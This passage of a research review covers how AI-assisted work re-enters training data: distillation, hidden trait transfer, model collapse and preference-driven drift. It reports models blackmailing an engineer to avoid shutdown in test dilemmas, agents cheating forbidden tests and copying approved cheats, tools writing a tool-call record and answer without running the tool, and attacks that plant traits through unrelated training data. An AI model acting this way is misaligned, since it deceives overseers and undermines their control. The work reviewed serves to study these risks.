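| | Ordinary distillation | 67.6% | 99.6% |
| | With corrected confidence | 70.6% | 69.9% |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary distillation raised the student's confidence but raised its accuracy by more, so the gap between them narrowed from 59 to 48 percentage points on the science questions and hardly changed on the tool tasks. These figures only partly support their claim that ordinary distillation makes overconfidence worse. The clearer damage was that confidence became less informative. On the tool tasks, the chance that a correct answer carried a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 8.5%, because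 the student was almost always certain. This damage is not inevitable, since a second model, Olmo-3-7B, improved from 35% to 50% on the same measure.

Developers can correct the student's stated confidence by having it try each question several times and replacing the confidence in its training examples with the fraction it got right. A model that guesses between 250 mg and 500 mg would then learn to say that it is 50% sure. But the developers need to be able to check the answers, and most published work doesn't come with a way to do that.

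Finished work also leaves out the doubts its author had along the way. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers trained each of five models on 800 of its own correct worked solutions, written without expressions of uncertainty. All five got worse at a mathematics competition. The strongest fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, or from 24 correct answers to 13 on an exam with only 30 questions. A model that never writes "this may be wrong" apparently has fewer chances to notice its mistakes. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about training on correct solutions with too much of the doubt removed.

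*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of remedies, describes ways to separate what the teacher understood from what it read off the answer. In one, developers show the teacher the answer without the question, see which predictions come from the answer alone, and remove those from the training signal. In another, they give the teacher the criteria for a good answer instead of the answer itself. Both work because the developers know what the teacher was given, whereas a company that collects a doctor's published replies doesn't know whether the doctor looked anything up.

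Even ordinary distillation, with no hidden material, can make a student too certain. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that students trained on one teacher response per question gave a narrower range of answers than the teacher. Averaging several responses to each question reduced this narrowing, but people normally publish only one version of a piece of work.

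A model's internal probabilities may reflect uncertainty even when its wording does not. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on invented biographies and tested them on people who were not in the training data. The models made up details, but gave them lower probabilities than facts they had learned. So a developer might be able to detect that a model is guessing a dose even if the sentence sounds just like the doctor's.

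### Recording what the tool supplied

If the record shows the doctor's question to the tool, the test result and then the dose, a model can learn to fetch the result itself. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) tested ways of training a model to look things up, using 200 questions that the model had failed to answer from memory in five attempts. The model gave confident wrong answers to 62% of them without tools, and to 41% with a tool but no special training. The figure fell to 24% when training rewarded or penalized the whole attempt, and to 9% when training judged each part of the attempt separately. The model learned from rewards rather than by imitating people, but the result suggests that it matters whether training singles out the decision to look something up.

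Tools can also prevent false confidence without any further training. *PEN-STACK* (2026) had three models write genome-editing plans that required six quantities only specialist software could calculate. Without the software, the models invented 97% to 100% of these quantities. When they had to use it and the system logged every call, all the quantities in their plans for 40 goals matched the software's output.

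A model can also learn to write the record of a lookup without doing the lookup. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 runs in which commercial models got a task wrong and no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool command and a final answer in the same piece of text, so the answer stated a result that the model had only predicted. This happened partly because the test software accepted the final answer before running the command. One open model in the study called its tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a different interface. A developer who trains on logs can reduce this risk by marking which text came from the tool and training the model only on the person's part.

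Extra detail in a log can also mislead a model about why people acted as they did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from video showing both the road and the dashboard. Braking turns on a dashboard light, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driver's braking very well but is useless when the model itself drives. If the dashboard is covered, the model has to learn when to brake from what is on the road, such as pedestrians.

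The same thing seems to have happened in a cited experiment that used a realistic driving game. A model given the car's recent path predicted human driving better than a model without it, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 for the other model, and needed human intervention more than twice as often. In the doctor's case, a full screen recording might show the doctor opening the prescription form after deciding on a dose. A model could learn to name a dose whenever the form is open, even if the test result has not arrived.

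To find out which cue matters, developers can change one cue and ask the expert what they would do, or let the model act and see how well it does. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a paper on robots, researchers have so far needed a separate fix for each case of this problem, unless they were able to keep asking the expert. Recording tool calls is still worthwhile because the model can't get the missing reason any other way. But developers also have to test the model in use, since it can predict the log almost perfectly and still have learned the wrong cue.

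### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) describe the experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Cloud's team instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the trait. They then trained a student, a copy of the original model, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before.

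The same thing happened when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through mathematics problems. A teacher trained to misbehave in many kinds of situations also passed on this misbehavior through lists of numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

Later work explains part of the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes a finding that the trait's transfer depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens (words or pieces of words). When researchers left those positions out of training, most of the effect disappeared. An instruction to love owls acts much like adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity. The student learns a similar addition because it helps predict the teacher's digits, and this addition also makes the student love owls.

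This also suggests why the effect is most reliable when the teacher and the student share a base model, the network each started from before further training. The same addition need not represent "owls" in a different network. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects.

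Researchers disagree about how much of this would happen outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the network unchanged and training a small addition to it. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the instructions that came before the question. A student trained with the model's default opening instruction mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only about 13% when tested with no instruction, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

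In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that one model, Gemma 3, did acquire a hidden trait when they trained the whole network, although in most runs the trait faded as training continued. So LoRA is not strictly necessary, but the effect looks fragile in both sets of experiments. Both used small models, and neither tested the initial training on vast amounts of public text, where most AI-assisted work would enter.

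Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that student models sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. A developer who tests the next model only for a tool's known bad habit could therefore miss a related one.

The unintended loop meets the condition of a shared base model when a company keeps training the model already in its product, as frequent updates probably require. A new model trained from scratch on public text does not share a base with the many different tools that helped write that text, so the effect should be weaker in that case.

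### Rewriting and editing

People often write something themselves and ask an AI tool to improve the wording. Gisler and colleagues tested a similar process by having GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model they had instructed to love a particular animal, faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. Another model then discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. In a second version, the sentences attacked the animal GPT-4.1 nano had been told to love, for example "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures."

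The table shows how much more often students chose the animal than students trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no preference.

| Teacher's favourite | Sentences unrelated to animals | Sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (could be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

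So a student could learn to like dolphins from thousands of sentences insulting them. When a neutral teacher paraphrased the insulting sentences, they made no clear difference, so the preference did not come merely from reading about dolphins. The effect was large for only two of the five animals, and Gisler and colleagues could not completely rule out small differences in meaning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result with a preference for tigers in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues found no transfer through numbers.

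Having another model rewrite the text does not reliably remove a trait either. In *Phantom Transfer*, a study of deliberate attacks, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a form of transfer that survived such rewriting and worked between different base models. Screening the content of text is therefore generally not enough to show that it carries no trait. A developer also needs to know which model produced the text and to test the trained student.

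In all of these transfer experiments, a model wrote the final text. In Gisler's experiment, the original sentences also came from a model, Claude. Software filtered the text, and nobody rewrote a sentence because it was clumsy or wrong. The experiments therefore apply most directly to delegated work that people accept unread and to text that people have a tool reword completely. They don't measure what happens when a person edits a draft.

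Editing could greatly affect whether a model trained on AI-assisted text picks up the tool's hidden trait. If an editor replaces 30% of the tool's words for reasons unrelated to the trait, about 70% of the words that carry it should remain. That might still be enough to pass on the trait, or the editor's words might prevent it. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which transfer nearly disappeared when a quarter of the training examples came from a teacher without the trait. But those were whole examples from a neutral model, while an edited paragraph can mix two authors within a sentence. People also rewrite what reads badly rather than editing at random, and a hidden trait by definition doesn't make a text read badly.

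Researchers could directly test how strongly a tool's preferences transfer through AI-assisted writing. They could give writers a tool with a known harmless preference, have some accept single suggestions, some edit drafts and some delegate the whole text, and train a copy of the tool's base model on each set. Training another copy on text from writers who used a neutral tool would show how much of any change came from the preference. Without such results, the strength of transfer through edited work is unknown, and the 48-point increase in preference for owls that Cloud and colleagues found is a poor estimate of it.

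A tool can also influence a model without writing any of the text it trains on. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI judge scored a student's answers and the student trained on the scores. Some of the judge's traits passed to the student, although the student saw nothing the judge wrote. The effect appeared with some pairs of traits but not others, and a pair that worked in one student failed in another. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* describes a related method that keeps only the examples a model with the trait agrees with. These results matter for raters who work with AI help and for anyone who asks a tool which of several drafts is best, because the tool's preferences determine which words the next model sees, even if a person wrote all of them.

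### When unaided work strengthens a habit

In some experiments, mixing AI-assisted work with unaided work dilutes the tool's contribution, as expected. Clarke and colleagues found conditions in which mixing strengthens it.

Researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction. A student trained on all the lists answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned anyone else.

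In the first data set, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so the student can learn to connect the hidden German influence to either. The task is easier to connect it to because it makes up most of each example. Ordinary questions don't involve that task, so the influence doesn't show in the student's answers to them. The added lists have the same task without the German influence. Only the name then distinguishes the two kinds of example, so the student connects the German influence to Michael.

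Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula. Let n_p be the number of examples that carry the trait and n_c the number of clean ones, and let q measure how closely the clean examples resemble the others, from 0 to 1. The fraction of the trait that appears when a question includes the name is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where a and c represent how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 lists alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 76%. If the added examples are unrelated (q = 0), it stays at 3%. The formula leaves out much of how training works, and Clarke and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis, but it fits the general pattern of their results.

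The same thing happened with human-written text. The researchers trained a model to name birds using obsolete names from an 1838 book, again for a user named Michael. With 600 such examples, at most 10% of the model's replies to Michael on other subjects sounded like the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 examples of modern bird names for other users raised this to 72% in one model and 77% in another. No AI teacher was involved, so the effect doesn't depend on a shared base model.

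The effect also appeared with bad behaviour, though less strongly. Some developers pair training examples of cheating with an instruction to cheat, so that the model connects cheating with the instruction and doesn't cheat otherwise. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model only on such examples, it gave harmful or hostile answers to 6.7% of general questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When the cheating examples made up 20% of the data and the rest were the model's own honest answers, the figure was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, it stayed at 4.5%.

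In the unintended loop, anything that distinguishes AI-assisted work from the rest could play the role of the name Michael. A coding tool might mark each file as AI-assisted or format comments in its own way. If the tool also has a hidden habit, the large amount of unaided code in the training data could teach the next model to show that habit only in files that look AI-assisted. The model will mostly work on such files, and a test on other files would not reveal the problem.

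This is still a conjecture for ordinary data, because the experiments used two small language models and data the researchers had constructed, and the clean examples usually had to match the others closely. The German habit appeared only with about 500 examples or more, even when there was plenty of clean data. However, large collections of public code contain many near-identical tasks, some done with AI help and some without.

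Removing labels that identify AI-assisted work may conflict with good record-keeping. When the researchers removed all the names from the German experiment, the effect disappeared in every setting they tried. But developers need labels showing which work had AI help to measure the assisted share or leave some of it out. Keeping these labels in a separate file that the model does not see in training would avoid some of the conflict, but it would not remove a tool's recognizable style.

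### Good behaviour that carries over

Training can also spread good behaviour to situations quite different from the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addressed AI models that took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on one test of the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though they had been trained to give advice and not to handle such dilemmas themselves.

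Training directly on cases like the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, reports that 3 million tokens of the advice data were as effective as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

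The reasons in the training data seem to have mattered more than the actions. According to Clauday, a model that blackmailed in 22% of cases did so in 15% after training on good responses, and in 3% after training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included.

This agrees with what Ortega and colleagues concluded from a simple choice between two boxes, that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". The model in the box experiment lacked a fact that the expert knew, while Claude lacked an explanation of why an action was right. Published work commonly leaves out both. For example, a programmer may check the date format with a customer and publish only the finished function.

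A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from an example. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing the rules and values their developers wanted them to have, then gave them the usual training on good behaviour. Two models with identical training on good behaviour could end up with different values, depending on which set of documents they had been trained on first. Similarly, a thousand sessions in which programmers check a date format might teach one model to protect the customer's data and another to satisfy a reviewer, and the difference would show only when there was no reviewer.

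Anthropic's researchers disagree about how far to trust such results, or at least stress different parts of them. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for the company's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on advice generalized, but training on examples that imitated the test did not. A low score on one kind of dilemma is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, especially if the training examples resembled that dilemma.

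The successful examples were also very different from ordinary AI-assisted work. Developers chose them to teach a model how to behave, and much of their value came from explanations that a busy programmer would not write down. A log of a coding session might contain some similar explanations. If a programmer tells the tool, "Don't delete that table until I've asked the customer, it may be their only copy", the log records both the careful action and the reason for it, while the repository shows only that the table still exists.

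## Mathematical models and experiments that repeat the cycle

A mistake that enters the training data in one round can fade, level off or grow in later rounds. The outcome depends mostly on how often people catch it, how much unaided work dilutes it, and whether people prefer outputs that contain it. Researchers have studied each of these factors with theorems and small training runs, but usually one at a time.

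### Errors from one round to the next

Let e(n) be the fraction of M[n]'s outputs that contain a mistake, and h the fraction of unaided people's work that does. Let δ be the errors that each new model adds because it imitates its training data imperfectly. As an illustration, suppose that

e(n+1) = (1 − α)h + α(1 − c)e(n) + δ.

The first term comes from unaided work and the second from the tool's uncaught mistakes. The formula assumes that people using the tool add no mistakes of their own.

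Suppose h is 2%, δ is 0.5%, and the first model learned only from unaided work. Its starting error rate is then 2.5%.

| Round | α = 80%, c = 50% | α = 80%, c = 5% | α = 100%, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| Eventually | 1.5% | 3.75% | No limit |

If people catch half of the tool's mistakes, the model ends up making fewer mistakes than unaided people do. If they catch one in twenty, it ends up making nearly twice as many. When all the data is assisted and nobody catches anything, the model's error rate rises by half a percentage point every round.

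The error rate settles at ((1 − α)h + δ) / (1 − α(1 − c)). If the catch rate c equals δ/(h + δ), which is 20% with these figures, the error rate is 2.5% whatever the assisted share is. More assisted work makes the next model better if the catch rate is above this threshold and worse if it is below. The catch rates in experiments on people, roughly 20% to 34%, are close to the threshold, so a small change in how carefully people check could determine whether more assisted work improves the next model or worsens it.

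The formula is optimistic in some ways. If people add mistakes of their own to 1% of their assisted work, the error rate of the model in the first column settles at 2.8% instead of 1.5%. The formula also assumes that people use the tool once per piece of work. If they use it twice, and a mistake in either use spoils the result, the second term doubles. With α at 80%, errors then level off only if people catch more than 37.5% of them. The value of c may also fall as the tool gets better.

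### Models that train on their own output

Researchers first studied the extreme case, in which each model trains only on the previous model's output and no person checks it. Shumailov and colleagues (2023 and 2024) proved that some simple statistical models inevitably collapse under this kind of training, according to the literature review in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026). At about the same time, Alemohammad and colleagues found severe degradation in such a loop.

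Rare content disappears because each model trains on a new sample of the previous model's output. Suppose one function in a thousand handles dates in the Hebrew calendar, and each model trains on 1,000 functions. There is a 37% chance that none of them handles Hebrew dates. If none does, the next model sees no examples, and no later model can regain the skill from the loop.

Common content also narrows, but this can be very slow. If a model fits a bell curve to n examples in the standard way, it underestimates the variance by one part in n on average. With 100 examples per round, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. With a million examples per round, it takes about 700,000 rounds to lose half the variance. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier researchers who consider this kind of collapse too slow to be a practical concern.

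But Shi and colleagues found that image generators can fail faster, by copying their training images. They started with sets of 1,024 to 32,768 small photographs and trained each new generator only on images made by the previous one. With the larger sets, the early generators made new pictures, but after several rounds the later ones could only copy. The average distance between a generated image and the nearest training image fell almost exponentially. With the smallest set, the generator was copying from the first round.

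The number of training images stayed the same throughout, but they held less information because they had bunched into tight clusters. Shi and colleagues slowed the change by choosing training images for variety. Similarly, a model may learn much less from a million near-identical date functions in public code than one would expect from their number.

The damage is harder to notice when a loop includes some new human text. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Briesch and colleagues (2023), who repeatedly trained language models on a mixture of generated and new real data. The text became less varied but stayed mostly coherent, so a person reading one output at a time would probably have approved each one.

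### Old data and fresh data

Companies can keep human work from one round to the next. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied simple linear models that train on the original real data along with everything that earlier models generated, and found that collapse is not inevitable. Each round's new data makes up a smaller share of the training data, so its errors matter less. For example, if the first round contributes 1 unit of error, the second ¼, the third ⅑, and so on, the total never passes 1.65 units, whereas it would grow without limit if every round contributed a full unit.

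Keeping the original work prevents a model from getting worse only if developers train on all the accumulated data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, note that a model can still get worse if developers train it on a fixed-size sample of that data, since the original work then makes up less of each sample. Companies do filter and sample what they collect, so an archive of old code helps only to the extent that they train on it.

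New human work helps as well, and two theorems from 2026 describe how much. Let f be the share of fresh, real data in each round, which corresponds to 1 − α in the unintended loop. Wang and colleagues considered a developer who adds both real and generated data in every round and keeps all of it. They proved that the model gets closer and closer to the real data, with an error after t rounds that is at most proportional to

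t^(−min(p, f)),

leaving aside a small correction when p and f are equal. Here p measures how fast the same training method learns from real data alone.

Suppose p is 0.5. If 60% of the new data is real, the upper bound on the error halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples, as it would with no generated data. If 25% is real, halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds, and if 10% is real, it takes 1,024 times as many. With 10% real data, the model still improves in theory, but too slowly to matter much in practice. The actual error may fall faster than the bound. Wang and colleagues' experiments with simulated data, images and text supported the theory.

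The theorem also assumes that the real data is what the developer wants. If the data has a fixed bias, the model approaches the biased version at the same rate. Even writing done without AI can have such a bias, because people keep some of the habits they picked up from AI tools.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied repeated training in which the developer keeps no data from earlier rounds. A share f of each model's training data is fresh, and the previous model generates the rest. When the errors in each round are small, an error from m rounds ago has shrunk to (1 − f)^(2m) of its original size.

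| Fresh data in each round | What remains of an error after five rounds | Test distribution after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | Spread far from the original |
| 50% | 0.1% | Some spreading, structure still visible |
| 90% | Almost nothing | Stable |

Old errors fade, but if every round adds new ones of at least a certain size, the model never matches the real data. The simple error formula behaves the same way, except that each round multiplies an existing error by α(1 − c). (The theorem has a square because Khelifa and colleagues use a squared measure of distance.) So checking and fresh data can substitute for each other. With α at 80% and c at 50%, an error shrinks to 40% of its size in each round, as it would with no checking and 60% fresh data.

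### What people choose to keep

Checking can't substitute for fresh data when the problem is something people like. Suppose 1% of a tool's functions come with the comment "fully tested", and people are 1.5 times as likely to keep a function that has this comment, whether or not anyone tested it. If x(n) is the fraction of M[n]'s functions with the comment, and 1% of unaided functions have it too, then

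x(n+1) = (1 − α) × 1% + α × 1.5x(n) / (1 + 0.5x(n)).

| Assisted share | After ten rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 10% | 41% |
| 100% | 37% | 100% |

The change between the rows is abrupt because a rare trait becomes 1.5α times as common in each round. If α is below two thirds, this factor is less than 1 and the trait stays rare. If α is above two thirds, the trait spreads until it is common. The comment would therefore spread at an assisted share of 80%, but a developer who had seen it barely change as the share rose from 50% to 60% might not expect this.

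Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out a general form of this process. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. The user picks one to enlarge, and only the enlarged pictures go into a public data set called JourneyDB. In their model, a person sees several outputs and picks one, with probability proportional to its appeal. If outputs with some rare trait have 1.5 times the appeal of the others, the trait's share of outputs grows by a factor of about 1.2 per round when people choose between two outputs and 1.33 when they choose among four. The factor approaches 1.5 as the number of choices increases. A tool that offers fewer alternatives therefore amplifies its users' tastes more slowly.

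If developers train only on the chosen outputs, the average appeal rises with each round until the model produces only the most appealing outputs the first model could make, with no variation in appeal. Ferbach and colleagues also linked this process to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to score well with people while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. When people choose among very many outputs, t rounds of imitating their choices produce the same model as one run of that training with a penalty of strength 1/t, so the penalty for ten rounds is a tenth as strong as for one.

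This weakens the case for treating imitation as the safer method. Repeated rounds push the model towards whatever people reward with their choices, much as reinforcement learning would, even though each round is pure imitation and nobody writes down a reward. The push gets stronger with each round. The same effect occurs when H keeps the first plan that seems good, and it doesn't require anyone to choose carelessly.

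In this mathematics, anything that the first model would never produce stays at zero probability, because selection can only make existing outputs more common. That safety property rarely applies to real models, which have few exact zeros. With a factor of 1.5 and only assisted data, a trait that starts in one output in a million reaches half of all outputs in about 34 rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator trained on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and an automatic classifier, used in place of people, selected 2,500 to keep. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, the generator drifted over ten rounds towards making only aeroplanes. In another test the classifier favoured any image that it could identify confidently, whatever its class. The classes still became more and more unequal, because some are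 easier to identify than others. When two thirds of the training data was real, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average score rose for a while and then levelled off.

They also proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if the chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, which is half when people choose between two outputs and a quarter when they choose among four. A larger share may still be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover it.

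Ferbach and colleagues assumed that people's tastes stay the same. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let tastes shift towards what the model produces. Suppose a coding tool writes long comments, and programmers who used to prefer short ones get used to them. They begin to keep more long comments, the next model writes more of them, and the programmers' tastes shift again. If developers train only on what people keep, many different outcomes are stable, and whichever output starts far enough ahead eventually takes over. Everyone might like the result by then, but only because the tool had changed their tastes.

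If every round includes enough outside data, the process ends in the same place wherever it starts. The bounds in Wei and colleagues' proof guarantee this only if the outputs people choose make up less than about a sixth of the data, even when people's preferences are very weak. The true limit is probably less strict, because such bounds allow for the worst case. The outside data also has to stay fixed, but a programmer who has come to like long comments will write them without the tool too, which changes that data.

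Some people may choose badly on purpose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports image experiments that mixed real photographs with outputs an attacker had selected. Real data moved the generator's outputs back towards the original mixture of images, but a limited amount did not defend against the attack.

### Checks by a compiler and checks by the model

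Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested whether software checks that don't depend on anyone's taste can keep a loop stable. They took four small code models and trained each for five rounds on 5,000 pieces of its own code per round. In some runs they kept all the code. In others they used an external check, either a compiler, which rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, or simple rules about length and repetition. In the rest, the model judged its own code, and they trained it only on the quarter it rated highest.

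The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a standard programming test, with the better check of each kind.

| Model | Start | No check | External check | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse with every kind of check. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external verification, but these results only weakly support that. The self-check came out ahead for three of the four models, and the differences are small. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the external check and the self-check differ by four to six problems, while SantaCoder's score with the self-check jumped by seven between the fourth and fifth rounds. On another programming test, MBPP+,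 the self-check was no longer ahead, and StarCoder2 did best with no check.

The advantage of external checks is clearer in the code used for training. In the fifth round, 90% of the code that passed the compiler check for Qwen2.5-Coder ran, compared with 32% of the code that passed the model's self-check and 33% of the code with no check. A self-check can stop working if a model comes to rate everything it writes equally highly. Selecting its top-rated outputs is then the same as selecting at random, so the check no longer changes what the next model learns.

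A compiler rejects code that can't run but accepts code that does the wrong thing, such as the function that puts the month first. A test on a real French customer file would catch that error, but Song and colleagues didn't try checks of that kind. They also added no fresh human code, so their loop was closer to a model training on its own output than to ordinary software work. Their experiments suggest that a weak check is no replacement for fresh data, but leave open how well a strong check would do.

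### The deliberate cycle on puzzles

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues had a much stronger link to the truth, which may be why they turned out so differently. In one of their puzzles, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where an item ends up after, say, 16 steps. The program in H's place asks the model where the item is after eight steps, then where eight more steps lead from there. When a question needs only one step, the program reads the correct answer from the puzzle.

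In the experiments, accuracy dropped only slightly from one level to the next. Errors could easily have multiplied, because each answer relied on simpler answers that might be wrong.

Several features of the set-up probably helped. The single steps were always right, so every chain of answers produced new, correct data. The program never split a question badly, and when the model's answers contradicted each other, it recorded a question mark instead of guessing. In the shortest-route puzzle, the program compared the model's suggested next step with alternatives and kept the one that seemed closer to the goal. The puzzles also got harder only after the model had reached 85% accuracy on the current size, whereas few programmers have a tool that is limited to small jobs until it does them well.

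Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate the program's way of splitting questions, so that they could call the program less often. They still needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls per puzzle. At a minute each, a person could answer 24,000 calls in 400 hours, so time alone would not have ruled out using people, at least for puzzles. But OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that using a human "introduces complications". A person gets tired, splits some questions badly and may accept an answer because it sounds right.

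### Chains of learners

Psychologists have long studied a similar process in people, called iterated learning. One person learns something from a few examples, then produces examples for the next person, and so on down a chain. Small preferences shared by all the learners can grow until they determine the result, whatever the first person was taught. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to language models.

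For example, suppose a chain of learners starts with someone who writes dates with the day first, and each learner sees three dates from the one before. A date such as 25/04/2026 shows that the day comes first, because there is no twenty-fifth month. But about 39% of dates have a day of 12 or lower and could be read either way. If all three dates are ambiguous, which happens about 6% of the time, the learner has to guess. Suppose everyone guesses month first. After the first such guess, every later learner also puts the month first, because none of them sees a reason to switch back. The original format has a 53% chance of lasting ten generations and a 4% chance of lasting fifty, even though every learner copies faithfully whenever the examples are clear.

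Ren and colleagues prove more generally that learners who share the same starting beliefs, and always adopt the explanation they find most likely, end up with one that those beliefs favour. Using the knowledge on a real task can prevent this by ruling out bad explanations. For example, a learner who has to read a French customer's file will find out that the month doesn't come first. But if two explanations both work, the task rules out neither, and the chain may lose the less favoured one.

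Experiments tested these ideas on GPT-4 and three other models, using puzzles about which objects turn on a light. The models learned from examples in their prompts, without retraining. The theory also assumes that every learner starts with the same beliefs. This assumption fits copies of one AI model better than it fits a varied group of people, though the mismatch is smaller if those people all use that model.

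In *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a chain of people each edited a news article to make it sound more human and less like language model output, then passed it to the next person. They competed with a simulated model that had supposedly learned the tricks of everyone before them. Participants kept finding changes they thought made the text more human, but the vocabulary became steadily less varied along the chain. Sentence structure showed no comparable change.

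These people were trying to be different from a machine, and the text still became plainer, so having a person in every round doesn't guarantee variety. The decline may have come from repeated editing rather than from AI. Also, most people who use a writing tool aren't trying to sound different from it.

Habits can also spread between models within a single round. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test. Agents could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. In the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, 33% of agents in teams cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid found that the gap arose because only the teams had been told that a submission would count as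 accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When Vaid told agents working alone the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated.

From the second round on, agents could also read a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions. The file labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted, so a cheat that worked looked like approved work. An agent that copied it would have learned to cheat by reading, without retraining. A coding tool that reads a company's repository might likewise copy a bad shortcut that a reviewer once approved. The error rate e(n) could then rise while M[n] is in use, before anyone trains M[n+1]. The error formula does not account for this.

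Each of these experiments includes only part of the unintended loop. Song and colleagues retrained their models without human participants. Mezeklieva studied people, but no real model learned from them, and Christiano and colleagues used a program in place of the person. Cursor runs the whole loop commercially, with programmers and frequent retraining, but its published results compare one version with another and don't follow an error or a habit over many rounds.

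A direct test could start with two copies of a small code model. One group of programmers would use the first copy and check its work against real files, while another group would use the second and accept whatever looked right. The researchers would retrain each copy on its own group's work, mixed with the same amount of unaided code, and repeat this three times. If the careful group caught 50% of mistakes and the other group 5%, the error formula predicts final error rates of 1.6% for the careful group's model and 3.2% for the other. About 1,400 test problems for each model would usually be enough to detect this difference.

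## How much AI-assisted work already reaches training data

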